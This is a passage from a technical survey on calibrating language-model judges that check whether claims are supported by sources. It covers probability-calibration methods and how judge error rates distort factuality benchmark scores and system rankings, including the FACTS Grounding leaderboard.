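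Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, point out that a classifier's probabilities become inaccurate whenever the class proportions in its training data differ from those in the real world. Many datasets for support judges deliberately include extra unsupported claims, so a judge calibrated on them will give probabilities of support that are too low for a system that rarely makes mistakes.

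The correction requires the new support rate, which is the number a benchmark is meant to measure. Its developers therefore have to estimate the rate another way, for example by labelling a random sample of the new claims. If they guess it instead, any error in the guess affects every corrected probability.

The correction also fails if the judge behaves differently on the new claims. If the unsupported claims in the new dataset contain subtle errors, such as one wrong digit, 30% of them might get the score in the example instead of 10%. The judge would then give that score to 80 supported and 240 unsupported claims, so the right probability would be 0.25, but the formula would still give 0.5. Changes like this are common. For example, Reader A wrongly accepted a much larger share of the unsupported claims on CNN than on FactCheck-GPT, and a change in the share of supported claims could not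 cause that difference.

The formula also cannot repair probabilities that were wrong on the original dataset, or account for annotators who define support differently. If the first annotators accepted rounded numbers and the new ones reject them, some claims change from supported to unsupported even though the text is the same. The support rate will fall, and a researcher could mistake this for an ordinary shift in the base rate. Applying the formula would then lower the scores of all the claims, when only those with rounded numbers need a different verdict.

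## Judges built or trained to give probabilities

A fitted curve can correct the overall level of a judge's scores, but it can't separate two claims that the judge scored the same. Separating them requires producing the scores differently. The simplest method is to ask the judge several times and average its answers. Some other methods train the judge to output a probability, and others read one from its internal activity.

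### Averaging several answers

If a judge writes a probability, a user can ask for it five times and take the mean. Ratings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 average 0.70. A majority vote over the same answers gives only "yes", which doesn't show that one rating was 0.2.

*Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference*, the source of the human probability ratings for video claims, tests averaging a model's answers on a small set of claims that all its annotators had rated. With one answer per claim, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL gave the right verdict 65.7% of the time. Averaging five answers raised accuracy to 85.7% and Krippendorff's alpha with the annotators from 0.59 to 0.67. A majority vote had the same accuracy but an alpha of only 0.61, so averaging preserved some useful information lost in the vote.

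Chance probably exaggerated the gain in accuracy. The published accuracies are all multiples of 1/105, so the test probably had about 105 judgments, with 69 right (65.7%) before averaging and 90 (85.7%) after. If single answers are right 65.7% of the time on average, a majority of five will be right at most about 79% of the time in the long run, whatever the mix of easy and hard claims. The single answers therefore probably scored below their long-run average, or the five-answer sets above theirs. The gains of the other models varied widely. Qwen3-Omni without reasoning went from 33 right to 60, its reasoning version from 77 to 80, and Qwen3-VL without reasoning from 65 to 70.

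The mean squared errors published for the same test can't be errors on individual claims. The value for Qwen3-VL's averaged answers is 0.0000156, but 14% of the verdicts were wrong, and most human ratings were close to 0 or 1. A score on the wrong side of 0.5 therefore has a squared error of at least about 0.25, so the mean should be at least 0.036, more than 2,000 times the published value. The published figure might compare the model's average rating with the average human rating, in which case errors in opposite directions would cancel out. Accuracy and alpha don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that averaging helped.

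Averaging a model's yes/no votes can give worse-calibrated probabilities than asking it once for a number. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) had models choose the better of two responses, and set the target probability by how often Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each response in ten tries. Gemma-2-9B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.140 when its score was the share of votes over ten answers. Using thirty answers barely reduced the error, to 0.137; more votes can't correct an error that most of them share. A single confidence rating, written after reasoning, had an ECE of 0.087.

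A user who can see token probabilities can get a mean rating without repeating the question, by weighting each possible rating by its probability. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean gave more accurate judgments than the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. The mean usually worked better when the judge didn't reason first, perhaps because written reasoning leaves most of the probability on one rating.

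### Training a judge to spread probability over bins

In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang and colleagues build a judge around this kind of average. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and give each bin its own special token. The judge reads the context and the claim, then assigns a probability to every bin token in a single step. Its score is the average of the bin values, weighted by those probabilities.

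Training needs a target for each bin. Suppose the human rating is 0.6 and there are only three bins, with values 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The method draws a normal curve centred on 0.6 and cuts it halfway between neighbouring bin values, at 1/3 and 2/3. Each bin's target is the share of the curve that falls within it. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the targets are about 9% for the lowest bin, 54% for the middle and 37% for the highest. A rating of 0.4 falls in the same middle bin, but its target gives more weight to the lowest bin than to the highest, so the judge can learn the difference between the two ratings.

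The table compares this target with two possible outputs from the judge.

| Bin value | Target | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Weighted average | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target probabilities *q* and the judge's probabilities *p*:

KL = Σ q × ln(q ÷ p).

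For output A, this is 0.09 × ln(0.09 ÷ 0.20) + 0.54 × ln(0.54 ÷ 0.50) + 0.37 × ln(0.37 ÷ 0.30), or about 0.05. For output B it is infinite, because B gives no probability to a bin that should have 54%. But B's weighted average is exactly 0.60, so its loss would be zero if training used only the squared error of the final score. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for training on the whole spread. Their analysis also shows that when the score is too low, the squared-error objective tends to push probability towards the farthest bins above the right value, not the nearest.

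The real models use 10, 20 or 100 bins and much narrower curves, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.1. Their training data come from three sources:

- Human probability ratings come from the sentence pairs of Chen and colleagues.
- Synthetic ratings cover two larger datasets that have no human probabilities. Four open models reason about each pair and estimate a probability. If their estimates differ widely, another model scores the quality of each line of reasoning, and better reasoning gets more weight in the target.
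- Ranking data show only which of two claims is likelier, for example before and after someone adds a fact that weakens the claim. The judge incurs a penalty unless it scores the likelier claim higher by a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, scores of 0.55 and 0.50 in the right order still cost 0.05.

### Better ranking, but not always better probabilities

The next table shows how the 14-billion-parameter version improved as Wang and colleagues added data. The first three rows give rank correlations with the reference probabilities, and the others give accuracy in percent. The zero-shot column gives the better of the scores from GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

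| Test | Zero-shot | Human ratings | Plus synthetic | Plus ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' sentence pairs | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Whether an indirect answer means "yes" | 0.734 | 0.536 | 0.564 | 0.747 |
| Rewritten science inferences | 0.783 | 0.735 | 0.789 | 0.787 |
| Effect of an added fact | 77.2 | 85.1 | 86.0 | 88.9 |
| Most plausible continuation | 75.4 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 95.7 |
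| Common-sense claims, from chains of explanations | 77.9 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Training on human ratings helped most when the judge was tested on sentence pairs like those it was trained on. On several other tasks, the judge did worse than a zero-shot model until it was also trained on synthetic or ranking data, and on the common-sense claims it remained worse even then. Some of the ranking data came from the same dataset as the plausible continuations, so the rise from 75.5% to 95.7% on that task is weaker evidence that ranking data help on new tasks than the improvement on indirect answers.

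A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities. When *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* tested this judge on Chen and colleagues' sentence pairs, its squared error was low (0.076) but its ECE was 0.147. One likely reason is a difference in scale. Wang and colleagues reversed the transformation that turned the crowdworkers' slider positions into probabilities, to get more sensitivity near 0 and 1. If the later test used the judge's output without converting it back, the ranking would be unaffected but many scores would be too high or too low, and a simple fitted curve could correct them.

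On questions with many possible answers, Wang and colleagues report an ECE of only 0.011 against the share of people who gave each answer. This is weaker evidence of calibration than it seems, because when people's votes are spread over many answers, most shares are small, and a judge that always gave low probabilities would also have a small error.

### CLUE's results on sound and video

*Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* applies the method to sound and video with a judge called CLUE. CLUE starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model that takes text, pictures and sound, and uses 100 bins with a standard deviation of 0.05. For text, it is trained on the same human ratings. The researchers had no such ratings for sound and video, so they trained it on averages of five answers from larger reasoning models, Qwen3-VL for pictures and Qwen3-Omni for sound.

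Each training batch contains only one medium. Videos produce much longer inputs than sentences, and training was less stable when batches mixed media.

The table compares CLUE with the best zero-shot result for each measure, so the zero-shot figures in a row can come from different models. The picture, sound and combined claims are from WikiVideo.

| Evidence | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, CLUE | Squared error, zero-shot | Squared error, CLUE | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, CLUE |
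|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | – | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.059 |
| Picture | 81.1% | 74.6% | 0.105 | 0.078 | 0.115 | 0.085 |
| Sound | 66.8% | 70.2% | 0.143 | 0.084 | 0.142 | 0.190 |
| Both | 54.0% | 70.1% | 0.152 | 0.079 | 0.185 | 0.084 |

CLUE has the lowest squared error in every row, although it has 3 billion parameters and some of the other models have 32 billion. On WikiVideo, Qwen3-VL-32B judged 81.1% of picture claims correctly and CLUE 74.6%, which contradicts the paper's statement that CLUE is more accurate than every baseline on all kinds of WikiVideo evidence.

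Qwen3-VL can make fewer mistakes than CLUE and still have a higher squared error if its mistakes are more confident. Scoring a supported claim 0.02 gives a squared error of 0.96, while scoring it 0.45 gives only 0.30, though both verdicts are wrong at a threshold of 0.5. Log loss, which penalizes confident errors even more, was 2.71 for Qwen3-VL on pictures and 0.50 for CLUE. A user who needs only verdicts at that threshold would do better with Qwen3-VL, the larger model, while one who plans to average scores or set a different threshold would probably prefer CLUE.

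On text, Qwen3-VL has the lower ECE, but CLUE has the lower squared error. A judge can have a low ECE even if it separates claims poorly, as with the invented judge that gave every claim 0.6. Qwen3-VL's scores on text cluster on a few values, so it probably gives the same score to claims that people rated differently.

CLUE's scores for sound seem too high overall. Their ECE was 0.190, and accuracy rose as the researchers raised the threshold. Another version, which writes its probability as ordinary text, did much better on sound, with a squared error of 0.034 and an ECE of 0.076. But it judged only 56.3% of picture claims correctly, so neither version is best for every medium.

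### Which parts of CLUE matter

The researchers also trained CLUE with one component changed at a time. Clotho is the dataset of short sound recordings. All figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Version | Clotho | Picture | Sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 95.8 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| Trained to predict one number by squared error | 49.8 | 61.0 | 41.1 | 58.5 |
| One teacher answer instead of five | 94.6 | 72.5 | 65.5 | 56.1 |
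| Several media in each batch | 95.2 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 59.8 |
| 200 bins instead of 100 | 95.5 | 69.9 | 67.1 | 56.6 |
| Full CLUE, shown only the claim | 71.6 | 46.5 | 61.0 | 48.1 |

Training on the distribution across bins made the largest difference. Averaging the teacher's answers made little difference on Clotho but seemed to add 14 points on claims with both sound and pictures.

That 14-point gain is doubtful, though. Every change to the default settings reduced accuracy on combined claims from 70.1% to between 56% and 60%, even doubling the number of bins, which should make little difference. The default result may have come from a lucky training run, or the researchers may have chosen the settings that did best on these claims. They don't report repeated runs, which would show how much the result varies.

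CLUE also learned to judge claims partly by their wording. Without the recordings, it judged 71.6% of Clotho claims correctly, almost as many as zero-shot Gemma 4 did with them (74.3%). Some of CLUE's 95.8% score must therefore come from differences in wording between the dataset's supported and unsupported claims, which may not help on claims from another source.

The mix of training labels also affected CLUE's scores, which moved towards zero as the researchers added more unsupported claims. With one unsupported claim for every two supported ones, its scores were spread most like the human scores, but it wasn't good at recognising unsupported claims. Like a fitted curve, a trained judge can therefore give probabilities that partly reflect how common supported claims were in its training data.

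### Rewarding an honest probability

Li and colleagues instead train judges to write the probability as ordinary text. When each item has several labels, the judge can learn to copy their average. When an item has only one label *y*, either 0 or 1, they use reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces an answer and receives a reward. If the judge writes *p*, the reward is

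1 − (p − y)².

Suppose 70% of labels for similar items are 1. A judge that outputs 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while one that outputs 1.0 scores 0.70. Outputting the true share gives the highest average score, even though the judge never receives that share for any single item.

The researchers gave both methods 50,000 labels, arranged differently. They tested the methods on 1,000 pairs of responses with ten labels each. The results in the table are for Gemma-2-9B.

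| Method | Training labels | Squared error from the label share | ECE | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence written after reasoning | None | 0.107 | 0.087 | 78.9% |
| Temperature scaling of token probabilities | Separate calibration set | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7% |
| Copying the average label | 5,000 items, 10 labels each | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Reward for single labels | 50,000 items, 1 label each | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% |

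The reward method came closest to the label shares and agreed most often with the majority. Its ECE was no better than that of a simple written confidence, so most of its advantage came from distinguishing between items. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it also had the lowest ECE.

Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed labeling budget works better when spread over many items with one label each than over fewer items with ten. Their experiment also changed the training method, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of items. All the training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to answer as different people, so the judges learned to predict the spread of Gemini's answers, which may be narrower or wider than the spread among real annotators.

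### Reading confidence from a judge's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, estimate from these numbers whether a judge's verdict is right. The judge compares two responses, reasons in writing, mentions any doubts and gives its verdict. The method then takes the activations *h* of the last token at a middle layer and calculates

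confidence = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d,

cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. This formula is a linear probe. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise the squared difference between the confidence and a label, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The judge itself doesn't change. For a support judge, an "unsupported" verdict with a confidence of 0.80 would become a support score of 0.20.

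The researchers trained each probe on 4,000 labelled comparisons, half with objectively correct answers and half with human preferences. They compared it with the confidence the judge wrote down and with the share of ten answers that matched the majority. The table gives the ECE for two of their judges. They didn't train the probes on the JudgeBench or RewardBench datasets.

| Judge and test data | Written confidence | Ten answers | Probe |
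|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, correct answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| Llama 70B, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, correct answers | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Qwen 32B, human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

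The probe usually had the lowest error, and it needs about a tenth of the computing required to generate ten answers. It did worse on RewardBench because that dataset is easier than its training data. Across the study's models, average accuracy was 86% on RewardBench and between 58% and 79% on the kinds of comparison used for training. The probe had learned confidence levels suited to those harder comparisons, so its estimates on RewardBench were too low. The judges' written confidence, which was too high elsewhere, happened to match their accuracy on RewardBench.

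The probe was better calibrated partly because it learned from 4,000 labels, while the written confidence and the repeated answers used none. Shen's Platt scaling greatly reduced ECE with only 200 labels, so a fitted curve might have closed much of the gap here. The probe was only slightly better than written confidence at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, a right verdict from Qwen 32B had higher confidence than a wrong one 71.2% of the time with the probe and 69.2% with written confidence. For Llama 8B, the probe's figure was 52.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

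*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) changes a judge's activations instead of only reading them, aiming to match the spread of ratings from several people. A small trained component takes the activations at one layer and the judge's original scores as input, and adds a correction to the activations. The later layers then run as usual. The paper measures the remaining gap between the judge's spread and the human one with Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical spreads and at most 0.83.

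Changing the activations of Qwen2.5-7B reduced the average distance over 14 sets of human ratings from 0.565 to 0.352. The best method that adjusted only the output scores, using labels from the same datasets, reduced it to 0.377, almost 90% of that improvement. On ratings of whether summaries are consistent with their sources, the distance fell from 0.772 to 0.209 with the output adjustment and to 0.159 with the changed activations. People give most summaries in that dataset the same high rating, so much of this improvement could come from learning how common each rating is.

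### Labels, access and new data

The methods need very different resources.

| Method | Labels in the study | Access to the judge | Evidence on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging answers | None | Text output | Nothing fitted, but shared errors remain |
| Bins, text only | Human ratings, synthetic ratings and rankings | Trainable weights | Mixed until training included synthetic and ranking data |
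| CLUE | Human ratings for text, teacher ratings for the rest | Trainable weights | Good on new WikiVideo events, weak from one medium to another |
| Reward for single labels | 50,000 model-made labels | Trainable weights | 73% agreement with people on another set of comparisons |
| Linear probe | 4,000 right-or-wrong labels | Activations | Better on JudgeBench, worse on RewardBench |
| Changed activations | Several human ratings per item | Activations, with the ability to alter them | Tests used other items from the same datasets |

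Most commercial models output only text, so teams using them are limited to averaging and fitting a curve. A team with an open model can use any of these methods, but it has to refit a probe if it retrains the judge, because the activations may change.

Training data in the right medium don't guarantee good results on a new source. A version of CLUE trained only on Clotho's recordings had a squared error of 0.370 on WikiVideo sound claims, compared with 0.163 for a version trained only on WikiVideo and 0.084 for the full CLUE. Clotho's recordings are mostly everyday sounds, whereas the support in news videos often comes from speech, so the two datasets test different skills. CLUE's method also transferred unevenly to a small Gemma model, which scored 94.4% on Clotho but only 53.6% on WikiVideo sound, well below the larger zero-shot Gemma 4.

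Even a method that trains no weights can be much worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli et al., 2026) estimated how likely GPT-4o's own claims were to be true. Its method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006 on trivia and 0.412 on questions that invite common misconceptions.

Small trained judges are still a good option when a benchmark has to check many claims whose type doesn't change. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, describes a small model that compares answers with a reference. Its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated from the start and almost perfectly calibrated after temperature scaling. For a support judge, the results above suggest trying a fitted curve first if the only problem is the level of the scores. Training is more worthwhile when the judge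 confuses supported and unsupported claims.

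## How judge errors change benchmark scores and rankings

Most factuality benchmarks report the share of claims that a judge accepts. That share depends on the judge's error rates as well as on what the system wrote, so judges that look equally accurate can give the same text very different scores.

### From error rates to a reported score

Suppose a share *s* of a system's claims is supported. The judge accepts a share TPR of those claims, and it wrongly accepts a share 1 − TNR of the others. The benchmark therefore reports

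reported rate = TPR × s + (1 − TNR) × (1 − s).

A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 gives a system with a true support rate of 0.60 a score of 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.66, which is too high. It gives a stronger system, with a true rate of 0.95, a score of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.87, which is too low. The score is correct only for a system with a true rate of 0.75, where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common.

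If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1. This factor is 0.6 here, so the true gap of 35 points shrinks to 21. The order of the systems stays the same as long as the factor is positive, meaning that the judge does better than chance. But a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from sampling noise, and a benchmark needs nearly three times as many claims to detect a gap that has shrunk to 60% of its size.

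If the judge's error rates differ between systems, the ranking can reverse. Suppose that 90% of system A's claims and 85% of system B's are supported, and that A paraphrases its sources while B copies more of their wording. The judge's TNR is 0.7 for both, but its TPR is 0.85 for A and 0.95 for B. A then scores 0.795 and B scores 0.853. Labelling more claims with the same judge would only make the wrong order look more certain.

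Wrong rejections change a highly factual system's score much more than wrong acceptances do. At a true rate of 95%, a TPR ten points lower lowers the score by 9.5 points, while a TNR ten points lower raises it by only half a point. In the example above, the judge rejects 13% of the stronger system's claims, and nearly three quarters of those rejections are wrong.

### When one claim can fail a whole response

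Some benchmarks count a response as supported only if every claim in it is supported, so errors on individual claims accumulate. If each response has five independent claims and 95% of a system's claims are supported, 77% of its responses are fully supported (0.95⁵). A judge that accepts 87% of the claims accepts only 50% of the responses (0.87⁵). The judge's error is therefore 8 percentage points at the claim level and 27 at the response level.

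Unsupported claims tend to cluster in the same responses, so real figures will differ from this calculation. Some errors also cancel out. If the judge misses the only unsupported claim in a response but wrongly rejects a supported one, the response still gets the right label.

Godbole and Jia used human labels to measure the effect. They ran five judges on the validation data of LLM-AggreFact, splitting its RAGTruth data into four kinds of text for a total of 14 datasets. The judges were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, Bespoke-7B, and the much smaller MiniCheck-FT5 and MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

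The table shows their results on summaries of media interviews, converted to support rates. TPR, TNR and balanced accuracy cover all six systems that wrote summaries, and the last two columns cover only one.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Claims accepted | Whole summaries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | – | – | 80.8% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.3% | 40.7% | 68.5% | 93.7% | 80.8% |
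| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.3% | 42.4% | 66.3% | 86.3% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-7B | 91.6% | 52.5% | 72.1% | 84.3% | 59.6% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 81.7% | 55.1% | 68.4% | 75.2% | 35.6% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 74.9% | 62.7% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 21.2% |

GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have almost the same balanced accuracy, but one accepts 81% of this system's summaries and the other accepts 21%. The correct figure is 51%.

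Such errors also mislead developers about how much room for improvement is left. According to the human labels, 81% of the claims written by the best of the six systems were supported. The best system's figure was 94% with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, which suggests the task is nearly solved, and 70% with MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

### Equally accurate judges reject different claims

The same trade-off appeared on most of the datasets. For both of the best judges, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B, TPR and TNR differed by more than 20 points on 7 of the 14 datasets. Which rate was higher depended on the dataset. Both judges accepted unsupported claims too easily in the interview summaries, but on FactCheck-GPT, a set of ChatGPT's claims checked against web pages, they were better at rejecting unsupported claims than at accepting supported ones. A developer who finds a judge lenient or strict on one dataset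 therefore can't assume it will be the same on another.

GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B also disagreed about which claims to reject. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both judges rejected by the number that at least one rejected. If each judge rejects 20 claims and 12 are the same, this overlap is 12 ÷ 28, or 43%. The overlap was below 50% on five datasets and below 65% on nine, and was lowest where unsupported claims were rare. Developers often read rejected claims to learn what their system gets wrong. With overlap this low, two teams that study the same system with different judges could find different problems.

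### Error rates that depend on who wrote the text

Six systems answered RAGTruth's search questions from the same kind of source, so their answers are a clear test of whether a judge's error rates vary between systems. The table gives the share of claims accepted by the annotators and by each of the two judges.

| System | Human annotators | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 96.8% | 95.7% |
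| GPT-3.5-turbo | 98.1% | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.4% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| Llama-2 13B | 93.0% | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 93.0% | 73.2% | 72.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.6% | 76.6% | 76.1% |

Bespoke-7B widened the gap between GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2 70B from 1.7 points to 18.2. A judge with the same error rates for both models could only have shrunk it. Bespoke-7B rejected only 4.3% of GPT-4's claims, so it accepted at least 95.7% of the supported ones. It rejected 26.2% of Llama-2 70B's claims when only 3.6% were unsupported, so it accepted at most 76.6% of the supported ones. Its TPR was therefore at least 19 points lower for Llama-2 70B than for GPT-4.

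This also put Llama-2 70B in the wrong place. Annotators ranked it third, but Bespoke-7B ranked it fifth, behind Mistral 7B, which had more than twice the share of unsupported claims.

The distortion is even larger in ExpertQA. Annotators accepted 83.3% of the claims by Microsoft's Bing Chat and 79.7% of those by a version of GPT-4 that retrieved documents before answering. GPT-4-turbo, acting as the judge, reversed this ranking by accepting 65.9% of Bing Chat's claims and 90.2% of GPT-4's.

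### How often judges get a pair of systems wrong

To measure ranking errors, Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems on the eight datasets with at least six systems. For each pair, they tested whether the systems' error rates differed significantly, first using the human labels and then using the judge's verdicts. A judge got a pair wrong if its verdicts showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, or failed to show one that the human labels did.

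GPT-4-turbo got 26% of pairs wrong on average and Bespoke-7B about a fifth, but they made different mistakes. On the interview summaries, the human labels showed no significant difference in any of the 15 pairs, but GPT-4-turbo found one in five of the pairs. On the council meeting summaries, the human labels showed significant differences in five pairs, and Bespoke-7B missed all five.

These figures probably overstate the judges' errors, because a pair counts as wrong even if its p-value only moves from just below 0.05 to just above it. The paper's text reports no outright reversals of a significant difference, though its detailed results contain one, by MiniCheck-RoBERTa on the search questions.

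Over six datasets with six systems each, Kendall's tau with the human ranking averaged 0.84 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.67 for Bespoke-7B. If there are no ties, GPT-4-turbo reverses an average of about one of the 15 system pairs in each dataset, and Bespoke-7B reverses about two and a half. The two judges have nearly the same balanced accuracy, so that metric is a poor guide to which of them ranks systems better.

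### Word overlap and split documents

Part of the variation between systems probably comes from how closely they follow the wording of the source. Godbole and Jia sorted claims into five groups by the share of each claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the document. The judges often accepted unsupported claims with high overlap. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of these claims. They also rejected many supported claims with low overlap.

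A system that copies sentences but changes one detail would therefore score too high, and a system that paraphrases accurately would score too low. The analysis is only correlational, and paraphrased claims may be harder to check for other reasons, such as needing an inference. Godbole and Jia cite work by Ramprasad and Wallace that is closer to a direct test, in which edits that kept a claim's meaning were enough to manipulate such judges.

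Splitting long documents creates a bias similar to the one that arises when judges check one video at a time. Judges with a short input limit check each piece of a document separately and keep the highest score, so they can wrongly reject claims that combine distant passages.

To isolate this effect, the researchers ran Bespoke-7B on whole documents and then on the same documents split into pieces of about 500 words. On documents longer than that, splitting made the judge accept about 6 percentage points fewer claims. The loss was largest on WiCE, which checks Wikipedia sentences against the pages they cite. On that dataset, TPR fell from 84.4% to 63.3%, while TNR rose only from 86.5% to 90.6%.

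Verdicts changed most where splitting separated words that the claim used together. For such claims, more than 10% of verdicts switched from "supported" to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets, and fewer than 5% switched the other way. A benchmark that uses such a judge would penalise systems for drawing on several parts of a long document, which is often what users want from a summary.

### Choosing a threshold for the right purpose

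A benchmark's developers can reduce these errors somewhat if they have human labels for at least one system. Godbole and Jia's experiment with Bespoke-7B's threshold covered all four kinds of RAGTruth text, including the one discussed in the first section. They treated each of the six systems in turn as the labelled one. The table gives the average gap between reported and true error rates for the other five, in percentage points, with the worst gap in brackets.

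| Text | No adjustment | Threshold for zero bias | Threshold for balanced accuracy | Equation inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 (6.1) | 1.9 (4.0) | 14.8 (19.6) | 15.3 (21.5) |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 (5.9) | 2.3 (5.0) | 10.2 (18.8) | 10.5 (18.8) |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 (22.3) | 3.4 (6.7) | 20.2 (27.9) | 7.2 (12.1) |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 (29.7) | 6.0 (13.1) | 19.3 (31.2) | 26.9 (43.7) |

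The "zero bias" threshold is the one at which the judge's estimate of the labelled system's error rate was correct. Using this threshold reduced the average gap for 23 of the 24 combinations of text and labelled system, while tuning for balanced accuracy increased it for 16. Inverting the equation above, with error rates estimated from one system, helped on only one of the four kinds of text.

Tuning for balanced accuracy does harm here because most of the claims are supported. Suppose 95% are supported, and a higher threshold raises TNR by 15 points but lowers TPR by 10. Balanced accuracy improves by 2.5 points. But the judge now wrongly rejects an additional 9.5% of all claims and correctly rejects only an additional 0.75%, so the reported support rate falls by about 10 points.

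A threshold with zero bias for one system will also be nearly right for another if the two have similar support rates and the judge makes similar mistakes on both. The business descriptions met these conditions least well, with true support rates from 73% to 97%, and had the largest remaining gap. On the search questions, the remaining gap of 3.4 points is large compared with the 7.8 points between the best and worst systems. The adjustment makes the scores more accurate, but perhaps not accurate enough to rank systems with similar scores.

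All five judges date from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Seo and colleagues found wrong human labels in similar datasets, so some of the labels here are probably wrong too, which would make the judges' errors look larger than they are. But newer judges still have the same basic problem. Reader A, the 2026 decision model described earlier, put the ExpertQA support rate 14 points too low, and human checks on a major leaderboard's judges also show the problem.

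### FACTS Grounding and its change of judges

Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard, hosted on the data-science platform Kaggle, tests whether models stay within a document when they answer a request about it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, which has 1,719 prompts, half of them private, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. A response passes only if every claim that needs support has it. The judges also disqualify responses that avoid the request, because a vague answer is easy to support.

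The score was the average across three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers used several judges because models tend to favour their own writing, and they found that these three rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. For each judge, they tested seven prompts on about 400 human-labelled responses and kept the prompt with the highest macro F1.

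The chosen judges differed in strictness. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a true positive rate of 95% and a true negative rate of 44%, compared with 89% and 55% for Claude and 83% and 68% for GPT-4o. Gemini accepted 71% of the public responses from OpenAI's o1-mini, while Claude accepted 63% of them and GPT-4o 50%. Averaging the judges' scores offset some of these differences. On the human-labelled responses, the published error rates imply an average score of about 82%, compared with the 85% that people accepted.

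A year later, in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) introduced a second version with the same prompts, slightly different judging instructions and different judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They compared the old and new judges on 320 other responses, 78.8% of which human labellers had accepted. In the table, each set of judges uses the instructions from its own version. The TNRs and acceptance rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

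| Judge | Version | TPR | TNR | Responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 98.8% | 14.7% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88.5% | 29.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 78.6% | 27.9% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 83.3% | 48.5% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 72.6% | 67.6% | 64.1% |

The old judges accept 85.9% of these responses on average and the new ones 70.3%. Switching to the new judges would therefore lower the score for the same responses by almost 16 points. The old average is 7 points too high and the new one 8 points too low. The 85.9% is only an estimate of how the original leaderboard would have scored these responses, because that leaderboard gave Claude a different prompt from the other two judges.

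Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The highest score was 83.6% in the 2024 paper and 74.2% in the 2025 paper, but this doesn't mean that models got worse. The two sets of results have no model in common, so they can't be used to convert old scores into new ones.

The new judges separate good responses from bad ones better than the old ones did on this sample, but their agreement with people is still modest, with a kappa of 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.32 for GPT-5. They also show the same pattern Godbole and Jia found. Their macro F1 scores are nearly identical (65.3 and 65.2), but GPT-5 is much stricter.

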